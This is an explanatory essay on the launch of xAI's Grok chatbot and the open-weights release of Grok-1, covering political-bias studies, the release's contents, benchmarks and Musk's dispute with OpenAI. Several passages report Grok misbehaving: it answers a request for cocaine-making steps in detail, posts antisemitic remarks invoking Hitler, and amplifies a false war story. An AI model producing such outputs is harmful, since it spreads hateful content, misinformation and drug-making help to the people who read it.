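# Grok's launch and the open release of Grok-1: what they show about Elon Musk's release strategy

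## From the founding of xAI to Grok's debut in November 2023

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk launched it that November as a paid feature of X, the former Twitter. On 17 March 2024, weeks after he had sued OpenAI, xAI published the model underneath, Grok-1, for anyone to download, run and alter. A year before that, Musk had signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. People have accordingly read the release as a principle put into practice, as a blow at a competitor, and as a retreat from the caution of the letter. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence. The old name fits the events of 2023 and 2024.)

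The order of events matters to all three readings:

- 2015: Musk co-founds OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and others.
- 2018: He leaves its board, saying that he disagreed with some of what the team wanted to do.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 9 March 2023: Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada.
- Later in March 2023: He signs the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model.
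- April 2023: He tells the television host Tucker Carlson that he plans a chatbot called "TruthGPT".
- 12 July 2023: He announces xAI to the public.
- 3 November 2023: xAI presents Grok.

### What a company can give away

A large language model, the kind of system inside a chatbot, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. xAI's first prototype had 33 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it without asking the company that trained it.

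The first stage of training, on a large amount of text mostly from the web, produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not learned to hold a conversation or refuse a request. Given a question, it may respond with more questions. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns the base model into a chatbot with a set manner and limits. When Rozado (2024) gave political questionnaires to both kinds of model for *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, on average 42% of the replies from five base models were unusable, compared with 11% for 24 chatbots. A company can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company can rewrite this prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights.

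A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can publish them, which makes the model "open weights". Open source in the strict sense means that others can use, study, change and share a system, and have what they need to do so. For a language model, that would include the training code and at least a good description of the training data. Musk says "open source" when he means open weights. This looser usage is common, but it obscures a real difference, since people who have only the weights can see what a model does but learn little about how its makers built it.

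### The announcement

xAI was modest about the product and proud of the speed. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) the company called Grok "the best we could do with 2 months of training", at the end of four months' work on the model as a whole. Its own benchmark scores put Grok-1 above the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and below GPT-4. The name comes from a Martian verb for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel, and the tone from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Grok had "a rebellious streak", xAI wrote, and would take on "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

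The other selling point was X. A language model's training data stops at a fixed date, but Grok could also draw on posts as people wrote them, which xAI called a "unique and fundamental advantage". For questions about the day's news, this was a real difference from most rivals. It also made Grok's answers depend on what X users were claiming. xAI warned from the start that the model could produce false or contradictory information. In April 2024, when many verified accounts spread a false story that Iran had attacked Israel, Grok turned it into a news headline.

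xAI first offered Grok to a limited number of users in the United States through a waiting list, and Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, reported that only verified X users would get early access. Musk told everyone else to sign up for Premium+, the top subscription tier on X. The wider American release came in early December. *Elon Musk Releases Generative AI Chatbot Grok on X* (2023) gave the price as $16 a month on the web, or $22 through Apple's and Google's app stores, and reported that Japanese users would get access in the new year.

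xAI offered no weights. Its post held a summary of the evaluations, a pointer to a short technical description and an invitation to apply for a job, and it made no promise to publish the model later. At its debut Grok was as closed as ChatGPT and in one respect harder to reach, because ChatGPT had a free version. Whatever Musk believed about openness in November 2023, he did not build it into the launch.

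Musk spent the launch weekend promoting Grok's personality. On 4 November he posted a screenshot in which someone asks Grok for step-by-step instructions for making cocaine. *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the reply, which begins "Oh sure!" and pretends to fetch the recipe. The spoof instructions that follow start with getting a chemistry degree. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* (2023), the reply ends by saying that Grok is "just kidding" and warning that the drug is illegal and dangerous.

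Musk's first screenshot, meant to show off a chatbot that answers questions others reject, showed Grok giving a humorous refusal. Musk seems to have noticed the problem. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot will help you make cocaine* (2023) described a second screenshot, which he posted afterwards, with a more serious and detailed answer. Salon's *Elon Musk begins testing on a snarky AI bot named Grok* (2023) reported his stated limit, which was that Grok, if pushed, would go as far as what a reasonable web search would turn up. That limit is looser than the one most chatbot makers apply, and xAI could enforce it only because every question passed through its own servers.

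### The promise of an "anti-woke" chatbot

Musk was complaining about ChatGPT before Grok's debut. In December 2022, after a Twitter user asked Altman to turn off the "woke settings", Musk replied that training an AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. He told Carlson in April 2023 that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. Oremus reported in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned* (Washington Post, December 2023) that Musk had accused OpenAI's programmers of "training the AI to lie", or to say nothing on sensitive subjects, while OpenAI had written in February that it wanted its model to avoid favouring any political group. Musk said his own system would be "a maximum truth-seeking AI", even where the truth gave offence. When Grok arrived, he called it "based", internet slang for someone who holds unfashionable opinions without apology,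 often right-wing ones.

These two promises easily conflict, because a chatbot that tells the truth regardless of offence will sometimes offend the people who bought it as an ally. Grok did so within two weeks of its December release. Oremus collected the complaints. When an anti-vaccine campaigner asked why vaccines cause autism, Grok answered that they do not. Asked whether trans women are real women, it said yes. It also endorsed diversity programmes, which Musk had dismissed as propaganda. The psychologist Jordan Peterson found it nearly as woke as ChatGPT. The Post put the same questions to Grok and got the same replies. Musk blamed the training data, drawn from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", and asked for patience with a beta.

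David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who had already measured ChatGPT's politics, gave Grok the Political Compass test. This online test uses about sixty statements to place a person on two axes, economic left to right and social authoritarian to libertarian. Grok landed on the left and libertarian side, close to ChatGPT and a little further left. Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Business Insider India reported that in a second reply he called some of the test's questions "outright ridiculous", and that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, had contacted Rozado within minutes to ask about his method.

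Musk had a point about the chart. Rozado agreed that it put Grok further left than some of his other tests did. But his overall verdict, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023), was still that Grok's answers "tend to often be left of center". Musk's goal had also changed, from truth whatever the offence in April to neutrality in December. Neutrality depends on where the answers fall between two parties, and may or may not coincide with truth.

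### What the early tests can bear

Rozado's full study is stronger evidence than one chart. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave eleven political tests to 24 chatbots, including Grok, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 tests. He asked each question separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and randomly varied the wording around it, so that no single phrasing could skew the result. A second model matched the replies to the answers each test allowed, and it agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time on a sample. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. Most of them scored as centrist on only one test, the Nolan Test. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* pointed out that Grok scored on the left like the others.

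Critics of such tests object that they force a model to choose from fixed answers, which is not how people use chatbots, and that the model's answers change with the wording of the questions. Rozado accepted the first objection but answered the second by reporting that scores varied by a median of about 8% between retakes. The tests therefore measure something stable, though narrow.

The source of Grok's leaning is less clear. Musk said Grok had absorbed the politics of the web, which fits Rozado's first guess, that Grok and ChatGPT had trained on similar text. But this seems to conflict with Rozado's results for base models, which were trained on web text without fine-tuning and scored near the political centre. He called those results inconclusive because random answers also score near the centre and base models often reply incoherently. He also suggested that developers might have fine-tuned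 their models on text from ChatGPT, giving them its slant. Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained Grok on their output. This makes Rozado's second explanation more plausible for Grok, but doesn't show that it applies to the 2023 version.

Changing a model's political lean was inexpensive. Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model on about 32,000 snippets of right-leaning text, drawn from magazines such as *National Review*, conservative writers and AI-generated imitations of both, and its test scores moved to the right. A version trained on left-leaning text moved to the left. xAI, or anyone else with the weights, could do the same to Grok.

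### Where Grok leans now

By April 2025 the results had changed. Rozado ran four of the tests on newer models and found that most were still left of centre, but Grok-3 was nearer the middle. Later measurements differ depending on the method used.

The political scientist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked ordinary Americans to judge chatbots' answers to contentious questions. Participants rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models available by late summer 2025, Hall reported in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. In June 2026, the Washington Post tested chatbots with questions that researchers had designed and counted which side's arguments each model gave. Grok still leaned left more often than not, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

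*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play and got a different answer. It put eight models through twenty unfolding scenarios, such as a union drive at work, and had three other models score the values on display from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven averaged between about +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, the only average below zero, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. Zero is also a doubtful midpoint, since the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5, which would put Grok further to the right than its raw score suggests. The variation may be the more useful finding, because a model that leans right on some subjects and left on others will look left-wing or right-wing depending on which subjects a tester picks.

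Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with Grok as its writer, provides extensive evidence of the model's politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles on government members around the world. They rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia was more favorable to the economic right and more critical of social liberals. Grok was one of the four models, and it also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians and found that Grokipedia placed the most conservative politicians further right, and the most liberal ones further left, than Wikipedia did.

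It is clearer how xAI shifted Grok's answers than where they ended up politically. The company repeatedly rewrote the system prompt in 2025, and The New York Times tracked the effect with questions from an ideology survey. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary, by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The changes came after Musk publicly criticized Grok for "parroting legacy media", and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had newly instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased.

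Over the 4 July weekend, xAI also instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI withdrew the instruction, then restored it on 15 July.

The Times also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, according to The Decoder, so a good part of the tilt came from the instructions. They are a few lines of text on xAI's servers, so people who download a model's weights don't get them. If the weights are those of a base model, they don't get the fine-tuned personality either, which was most of what xAI had advertised in November 2023.

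## The case that the release put a principle into practice

Musk was criticizing OpenAI's secrecy before he had a model of his own to publish. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had started as "open-source & non-profit" and was no longer either (Fortune, 2022). On 17 February 2023 he wrote that he had named the company "Open" AI because its work was supposed to be open source, and that he had wanted a counterweight to Google. He complained that it had instead become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023). Musk incorporated xAI about three weeks later and sued OpenAI the following year.

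Other people made the same complaint, so it is harder to dismiss as a private grudge. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, its 98-page paper disclosed little about how the model was made. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, responded that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI", according to Fortune (2023). Musk told CNBC that year that OpenAI's change was like founding an organization to save the Amazon rainforest and seeing it become a lumber company, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says 'I am the reason OpenAI exists'*.

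All of this concerned someone else's company, but Musk came closer to a policy for his own in November 2023, shortly after Grok's debut, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about open-sourcing base models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he calls himself "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps with a delay, and suggests six months. He did not promise to release Grok. But xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, about five months after finishing the first stage of its training in October 2023. This is the best single piece of evidence that he acted on principle, because the timing fits what he told Fridman more than three months before he sued OpenAI.

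He also gave a reason, telling Fridman that when he helped start OpenAI, Google employed perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and had "basically infinite money", and that its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety. Musk's remedy was a nonprofit that would share its work, so that no single company could control the technology. A model that anyone can copy serves that aim in a way that a cheap subscription doesn't. xAI rewrote Grok's standing instructions several times in 2025, and subscribers had to take each new version. Someone who downloaded Grok-1 in 2024 still has the same model, which xAI cannot alter or take back.

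Musk announced the release six days ahead, on Monday 11 March, in a one-sentence post quoted by Quartz: "This week @xAI will open source Grok". Once the weights were out, he told OpenAI on X, "Tell us more about the 'Open' part of OpenAI", as News Arena India reported. The joke was fair, since he had complained for fifteen months that OpenAI was closed and had now opened his own model, but someone motivated by competition could have made it just as easily.

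Musk was still taking the same side in July 2026. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking American policymakers to promote open-weight models. They argued that such models make advanced AI cheaper to adapt and spread it through the economy. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some officials in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. In *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Shepard (2026) noted that the letter did not mention China and that wider use of open models would also sell more of Nvidia's chips.

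Musk gave the letter his "full support" on X, but SpaceX had not signed it, at least at first, according to AskFuzz, a small technology site. OpenAI, which Musk had attacked for being closed, did sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic stayed out. Musk's post is good evidence that he hasn't changed his mind since 2022, but poor evidence of how much he would give up for the principle, since he gave up nothing by posting it. Releasing Grok-1 did mean giving something up, and how much depends on what the release contained.

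### What xAI gave away and what it kept

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) is a few paragraphs long, and the instructions that came with the download are not much longer. Together they describe a generous licence and an incomplete package.

| | Published on 17 March 2024 | Kept by xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base weights from the end of the first training stage, and the network's design | The fine-tuned chatbot that X subscribers used |
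| Code | A short program to load and run the model | The code that trained it |
| Data | Nothing | The training text and the live feed of X posts |

The Apache 2.0 licence covers both the weights and the code, so anyone may alter the model, build it into products, sell them and pass the weights on without asking xAI. These are the terms an advocate of open source would want. xAI did not fully repeat them for Grok-2, which it later released under its own licence.

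xAI, however, described the training data only as "a large amount of text data". On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison remarked in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024) that there was very little information on what xAI had trained the model on. Schmidt had objected to a similar lack of information in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. Grok-1 therefore falls short of the strict meaning of open source. Without the data, researchers can't trace an odd answer to the text behind it or retrain the model with part of that text left out.

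Musk had made this criticism himself four months before the release. He asked Fridman what source is open when a trained model is just a giant file of numbers. He said that the code runs to very few lines and that most of the software work goes into curating the data, separating the good from the bad. xAI then published the weights but not the curated data. In xAI's defence, this was normal among companies that release weights. Mistral, the French company whose Mixtral was then among the best open models, had not explained how it trained Mixtral either.

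xAI had a commercial reason to hold on to the feed of X posts, one of Grok's selling points. As Mollman pointed out, Musk had already threatened Microsoft with a lawsuit for training AI on Twitter's data. His post of December 2022 is awkward here. In it he announced that he had just cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's database, and a sentence or two later he complained that OpenAI was no longer open. One can reconcile the two, if the idea was that only an open nonprofit deserved the data. But a policy of openness for models and ownership for data happens to suit someone who owns a social network.

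The released version was a base model, so it also lacked the personality that xAI had advertised. Techzine reported that the release did not yet allow for interactive applications. A company with enough money could fine-tune the model into a chatbot, but it would have to supply the example conversations and the personality itself.

Outsiders did learn immediately that Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters. Days earlier, TechTarget's *Elon Musk plans to take xAI chatbot Grok open source* had described it as comparable in size to Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion.

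### Why the model was so hard to run

Grok-1 is a mixture of experts, a design that saves computation by using only part of the network at a time. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through 64 layers. Every layer contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the two experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighting the higher-scoring one more heavily.

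Not everything sits in the experts. The parts that relate each token to the ones before it, for instance, work on every token. The file that accompanies the weights, xAI's *grok-1*, puts the number of active parameters at 86 billion, and this is enough to work out the split. Let *e* be the number of parameters, in billions, that belong to one expert across all layers, and *s* the number that every token uses:

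8*e* + *s* = 314

2*e* + *s* = 86

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 6*e* = 228, so *e* is 38. The eight experts together hold 304 billion parameters, and the shared parts hold 10 billion. (xAI's blog post says that 25% of the weights are active, which would be 78.5 billion. That is simply two experts out of eight, and it ignores the shared parts.)

The network's dimensions can be used to check this estimate. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that each expert in a layer consists of three grids of numbers, each 6,144 by 32,768, or about 604 million parameters in all. Eight experts in each of 64 layers therefore have about 309 billion parameters, which leaves about 5 billion for the rest of the model. The two estimates differ by less than 2% of the model's parameters, and in both, nearly all of the parameters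 are in the experts.

The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and a computer has to keep all eight loaded. xAI stored each parameter in eight bits, or one byte, so 314 billion parameters need 314 gigabytes. The download was 318 gigabytes, split into 770 pieces according to Lockwood. The extra four gigabytes are probably the scaling factors needed for numbers stored at such low precision. The Nvidia A100, a standard card for this work and the one xAI had used to train Grok, came with at most 80 gigabytes. Four of them hold 320, which leaves less than two gigabytes for the calculation itself, so in practice people needed eight.

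No single graphics card of the time had nearly enough memory to run Grok-1, and few university groups had a spare server with eight A100s. The program that xAI supplied added to the difficulty because, as xAI warned, its handling of the model's experts was "not efficient". xAI explained that it had chosen simple code so that people could check that the model was working correctly. That is a defensible choice for a reference version, but it left others to make Grok-1 usable.

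Musk acknowledged the hardware problem, telling Fridman that running "really deep intelligence" takes a lot of computing power and that a PC in the basement won't do, "at least not yet". This somewhat weakens the argument about control. If the purpose of publishing weights is to stop a few rich companies from owning the technology, releasing a model that only well-equipped organizations can run partly achieves that.

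### How good it was

Engineers at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, ran the model within days and published the results in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They compared Grok-1 with Llama 2, Mixtral and two older open models, BLOOM and OPT, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They gave each model five worked examples before it answered. Grok-1 ran so slowly that they tested only three of the exam's 57 subjects.

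| Model | Parameters | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33% | – |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25% | – |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so the two older models had hardly learned any of this mathematics. Grok-1 had clearly learned some, but no more than Mixtral, which has less than a sixth as many parameters. The engineers called its performance "underwhelming" for a model that needs so much hardware.

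The sections have too few questions to rank the top models. High school mathematics has 270, so Grok-1's lead over Mixtral there is three questions. The other two sections have 100 each, and Mixtral's leads of five and seven questions could easily be luck. The results also don't contradict the 73% that xAI announced for Grok-1 on the whole exam in November 2023, a figure that Prompting Guide repeats, because three subjects are a small and difficult sample. Still, a developer choosing an open model in March 2024 had no obvious reason to pick Grok-1 over one that was far cheaper to run.

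The same team measured toxicity by giving each model openings of texts that models tend to continue offensively. An automated rater scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Grok-1 averaged 0.355 and Mixtral 0.378, against 0.255 for GPT-3.5 and 0.222 for GPT-4. It seems unlikely that xAI wanted Grok-1 to be toxic, though Asif and colleagues raised the possibility because of the company's talk of rebelliousness. The published model had never had any training in personality, and Mixtral scored slightly worse without any such marketing. Asif and colleagues also noted that the training stages that usually reduce toxicity come later.

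Grok-1's mediocre results complicate the argument that Musk released it on principle. He gave away a model that took 8,000 A100 GPUs to train, by his account, and few companies had released one so large. But by March 2024 it could no longer win many customers from competitors, so giving it away was a smaller sacrifice than the cost of training suggests.

### What people did with the weights

Volunteers and companies quickly fixed some of the practical problems. The developers of ColossalAI, a toolkit for running large models across several processors, rewrote the model for PyTorch, which most AI researchers use, and converted the weights to match. In notes that AlphaNeural reproduces, they credit two other developers with a compatible version of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. On Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, a user called Arki05 posted compressed copies ranging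 from 112 to 260 gigabytes. The smallest stores each parameter in fewer than three bits, which makes it somewhat less accurate but lets it fit on two A100s instead of eight. All of this work depended on xAI's permission to alter and redistribute the model, which is how open source is meant to work.

Interest seems to have faded early. xAI's *grok-1* page on Hugging Face had about 2,130 likes four months after the upload and only about 150 more by the twelfth month. Likes are a crude measure, because people do not go back to like an old model and a researcher may use one for a year without liking its page.

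Lo, Huang and their colleagues, who work at universities in Macau, Edinburgh, Beijing and Hong Kong and at a private company, show what researchers could do with Grok-1. They compared it with Mixtral and with DeepSeekMoE, a small Chinese model, to find out whether the experts in such models specialize or all learn much the same thing. They first measured how alike the experts' weights were, on a scale where 1 means two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Grok-1's experts scored close to 0, while Mixtral's mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers suspect that Mistral made Mixtral's experts by copying a smaller model eight times.

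Lo and colleagues then ran text through every expert, including those the router had not selected, and compared the outputs. Grok-1's experts gave very similar outputs even though their weights had almost nothing in common. The researchers called this surprising and guessed that each expert is so large that it learns a bit of everything. Within a single layer, a Grok-1 expert has more than three times as many parameters as a Mixtral expert and about seventy times as many as a DeepSeekMoE expert.

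This work requires reading the weights and the signals between layers, which nobody could do through a chat window. The release made this contribution to research possible, but xAI's omissions and the model's size limited it. The team contrasts models that a company trained from scratch with ones that it may have copied from an earlier model. With no training code to check, the team had to rely on xAI's word about which kind Grok-1 was. It confirmed its main results for the other two models on texts of 84,000 to 266,000 tokens, but stopped at about 1,100 for Grok-1 because it lacked the computing power.

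A good test of whether the release served research is how many groups ran Grok-1's weights and learned something they couldn't have learned from Mixtral at a fraction of the cost. A citation count can't settle this, because a paper can cite a model without running it. The most promising candidate for such a finding is that Grok-1's experts produce similar outputs. If the pattern holds on longer texts and in other models with very large experts, then researchers learned something from Grok-1 that they couldn't have learned from smaller models.

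The weights also let researchers test Musk's claim that Grok's left-leaning answers came from internet text. The published model had not been fine-tuned, so they could give it Rozado's questionnaires, repeating them many times to allow for unusable replies, and compare its scores with those he recorded for the chatbot. If the model scored near the centre, the slant probably arose in xAI's fine-tuning. If it leaned left, Musk's explanation would be more plausible, although only xAI could say what the training text contained.

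## The case that the release was a move against OpenAI

When Musk sued OpenAI for keeping its technology secret, xAI was keeping Grok's secret too. Eleven days later he promised to open Grok. People who see the release as a move against OpenAI start from that sequence:

- 29 February 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, in a California state court.
- 1 March: OpenAI rejects the suit and suggests that Musk has regrets, as Metz (2024), in *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it*, reported.
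- 5 March: OpenAI publishes emails that Musk exchanged with its founders between 2015 and 2018.
- 6 March: Musk mocks the company in several posts on X, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*. He offers to drop the suit if OpenAI renames itself "ClosedAI".
- 11 March: Musk promises to open Grok that week. The same day he calls OpenAI a "lie", a remark that made the headline of Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says xAI Will Open Source Grok* (2024).
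- 17 March: xAI publishes the weights.

Openness was central to the suit. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had won his support for a nonprofit that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and would publish its technology unless there were safety reasons not to. He said OpenAI had then kept the design of GPT-4 secret to make money for itself and Microsoft. He asked the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public again. TechTarget described the claim as breach of contract, but Musk produced no signed contract. He relied on emails and on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, in which the founders promised to open-source technology "when applicable".

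Publishing Grok-1 removed the objection that Musk was demanding from OpenAI something he did not do himself. The model did not threaten OpenAI's sales, so if the release was an attack, its target was OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI suspected that the lawsuit had a more practical purpose. In a court filing that Fortune (2024) described the day after Musk's promise, it raised the fear that he wanted to learn about its technology through discovery, the stage of a case in which each side can demand the other's internal documents.

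Musk had suggested a six-month delay to Fridman, which would have meant a release in May 2024 if counted from Grok's debut. xAI released the model in March. The lawsuit could easily account for those two months, but it explains less well why Musk released the model at all, because he spoke to Fridman before the suit, though well after his public feud with OpenAI began.

### The emails of January 2016

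The emails OpenAI published on 5 March matter more than the dates because they are evidence of what Musk believed about openness before he had a competitor to embarrass. The GitHub user sdan (2024) posted a copy of the text the next day, including the message that started the exchange.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name OpenAI has blacked out wrote to Musk about open-source AI. The writer had seen Musk and his colleagues recommend it in interviews, and warned him that their approach might make the world less safe. The message linked to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and to Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research.

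Sutskever replied with a summary of the essay's argument, which depends on two conditions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so suddenly that whoever gets there first has no time to correct a mistake and nobody else has time to catch up. The second is that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both hold, a careful laboratory needs a head start to do the extra safety work. If it publishes everything, it loses that head start, and someone unscrupulous with enough hardware can use the published methods, skip the safety work and finish first.

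Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

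OpenAI (2024) took this to mean that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Its post quotes Sutskever's email only up to the parenthesis about recruitment, although the full email was available underneath and The Independent's *OpenAI fight spills out into public as company releases emails* also reported the parenthesis. The omission spared OpenAI some embarrassment, since the parenthesis gives recruitment, rather than the public good, as a motive for its early openness.

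A one-word reply typed in five minutes would be weak evidence on its own, but Musk gave similar answers at other times. In June 2015 Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", along with several other plans, and Musk replied "Agree on all". In March 2016 Brockman sent him a draft answer for *Wired* magazine, which explained that OpenAI would give away its research for now but might later hold back a dangerous technology. Musk replied "Sounds good". It is hard to believe, after three such replies, that he thought OpenAI had promised to publish everything forever.

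Musk's best reply is that OpenAI kept secrets for profit, when he had agreed to secrecy for safety. Sutskever had argued for keeping a dangerous technology away from reckless people, which doesn't justify hiding a model's design from competitors while selling access to the model. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both safety and competition. Musk could accept the first reason and object to the second without contradicting anything he wrote in 2016. In April of that year, he had also written that the point of OpenAI was to keep the power of AI widely distributed, "not controlled by any one company or person".

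Musk's lawsuit weakened this reply. He alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside OpenAI's licence to Microsoft. If he was right, the moment Sutskever described had arrived, and OpenAI was closing up as they had agreed. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI, which helped it against Musk's licence claim but weakened Sutskever's email as an excuse for secrecy in 2023.

A later email fits the tactical reading better than the "Yup" does. On 1 February 2018 Musk forwarded a message about OpenAI's chances against Google and called its author "exactly right". The message argued that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might make things worse by continuing to do open research, because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. Musk's comment was mainly about Tesla as a source of money, so he may not have meant to endorse every line. Still, he praised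 an argument in which whether openness is a good idea depends on who is ahead. OpenAI was behind Google in 2018 but had ideas worth copying, whereas xAI, which was behind OpenAI in 2024, had little to lose if others copied Grok-1.

The emails also complicate Musk's complaints about profit. OpenAI's post says that in late 2017 he wanted a for-profit company in which he would be chief executive, own a majority stake and, at first, control the board. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that he had also pressed OpenAI to raise billions of dollars. OpenAI gave this account while defending itself in court, but Musk conceded part of it at the trial two years later, testifying that he had supported a for-profit entity.

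### What xAI has opened since

If Musk released Grok-1 out of conviction, xAI should have kept releasing models openly after the dispute with OpenAI stopped making headlines. Its record of doing so up to early December 2026 is poor.

| Model | Introduced | Weights published | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | No | – |
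| Grok-2 | August 2024 | August 2025, as "Grok 2.5" | xAI's own |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | – |
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | July to September 2026 | No | – |

xAI announced Grok-1.5 less than two weeks after publishing Grok-1. It must have been close to finished when Musk was asking OpenAI about the "Open" in its name, so he was giving away a model that he was about to replace. That is compatible with what he told Fridman about a delay. But a policy of delayed release has to produce the later releases too, and xAI never published Grok-1.5.

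The policy more or less worked in only one case, Grok-2. At Grok 3's launch in February 2025, Musk said that xAI would open Grok-2 in the coming months, and it did so in August, a year after the model's debut. The terms were tighter than for Grok-1. xAI's licence allows research and other non-commercial use, and lets businesses use the model if they follow the company's acceptable use policy. It bars everyone from using Grok 2.5 or its output to train other AI models, except modified versions of Grok 2.5. Apache 2.0, the licence for Grok-1, has no such ban. The clause protects xAI from distillation, which xAI had itself practised on OpenAI's models.

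Earlier that month, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which xAI had used for Grok-1 and was about to abandon. The models were new and already fine-tuned for conversation and reasoning, and the larger one could run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. OpenAI kept its best models and its training data to itself, as xAI did. By the end of that summer the two companies had roughly the same policy, and OpenAI's terms were more generous. Musk could fairly say that he had got there first, by seventeen months, but no longer that xAI was open and OpenAI was closed.

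When Musk released Grok 2.5, he said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which meant February 2026. By early December it was more than nine months late. Fear of losing sales can hardly explain the delay, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3 or Grok 4. The company may have other reasons. For example, its newer models may share so much with the old ones that releasing the weights would help competitors. But much of Musk's accusation against OpenAI was that it withheld models to keep competitors from learning about them.

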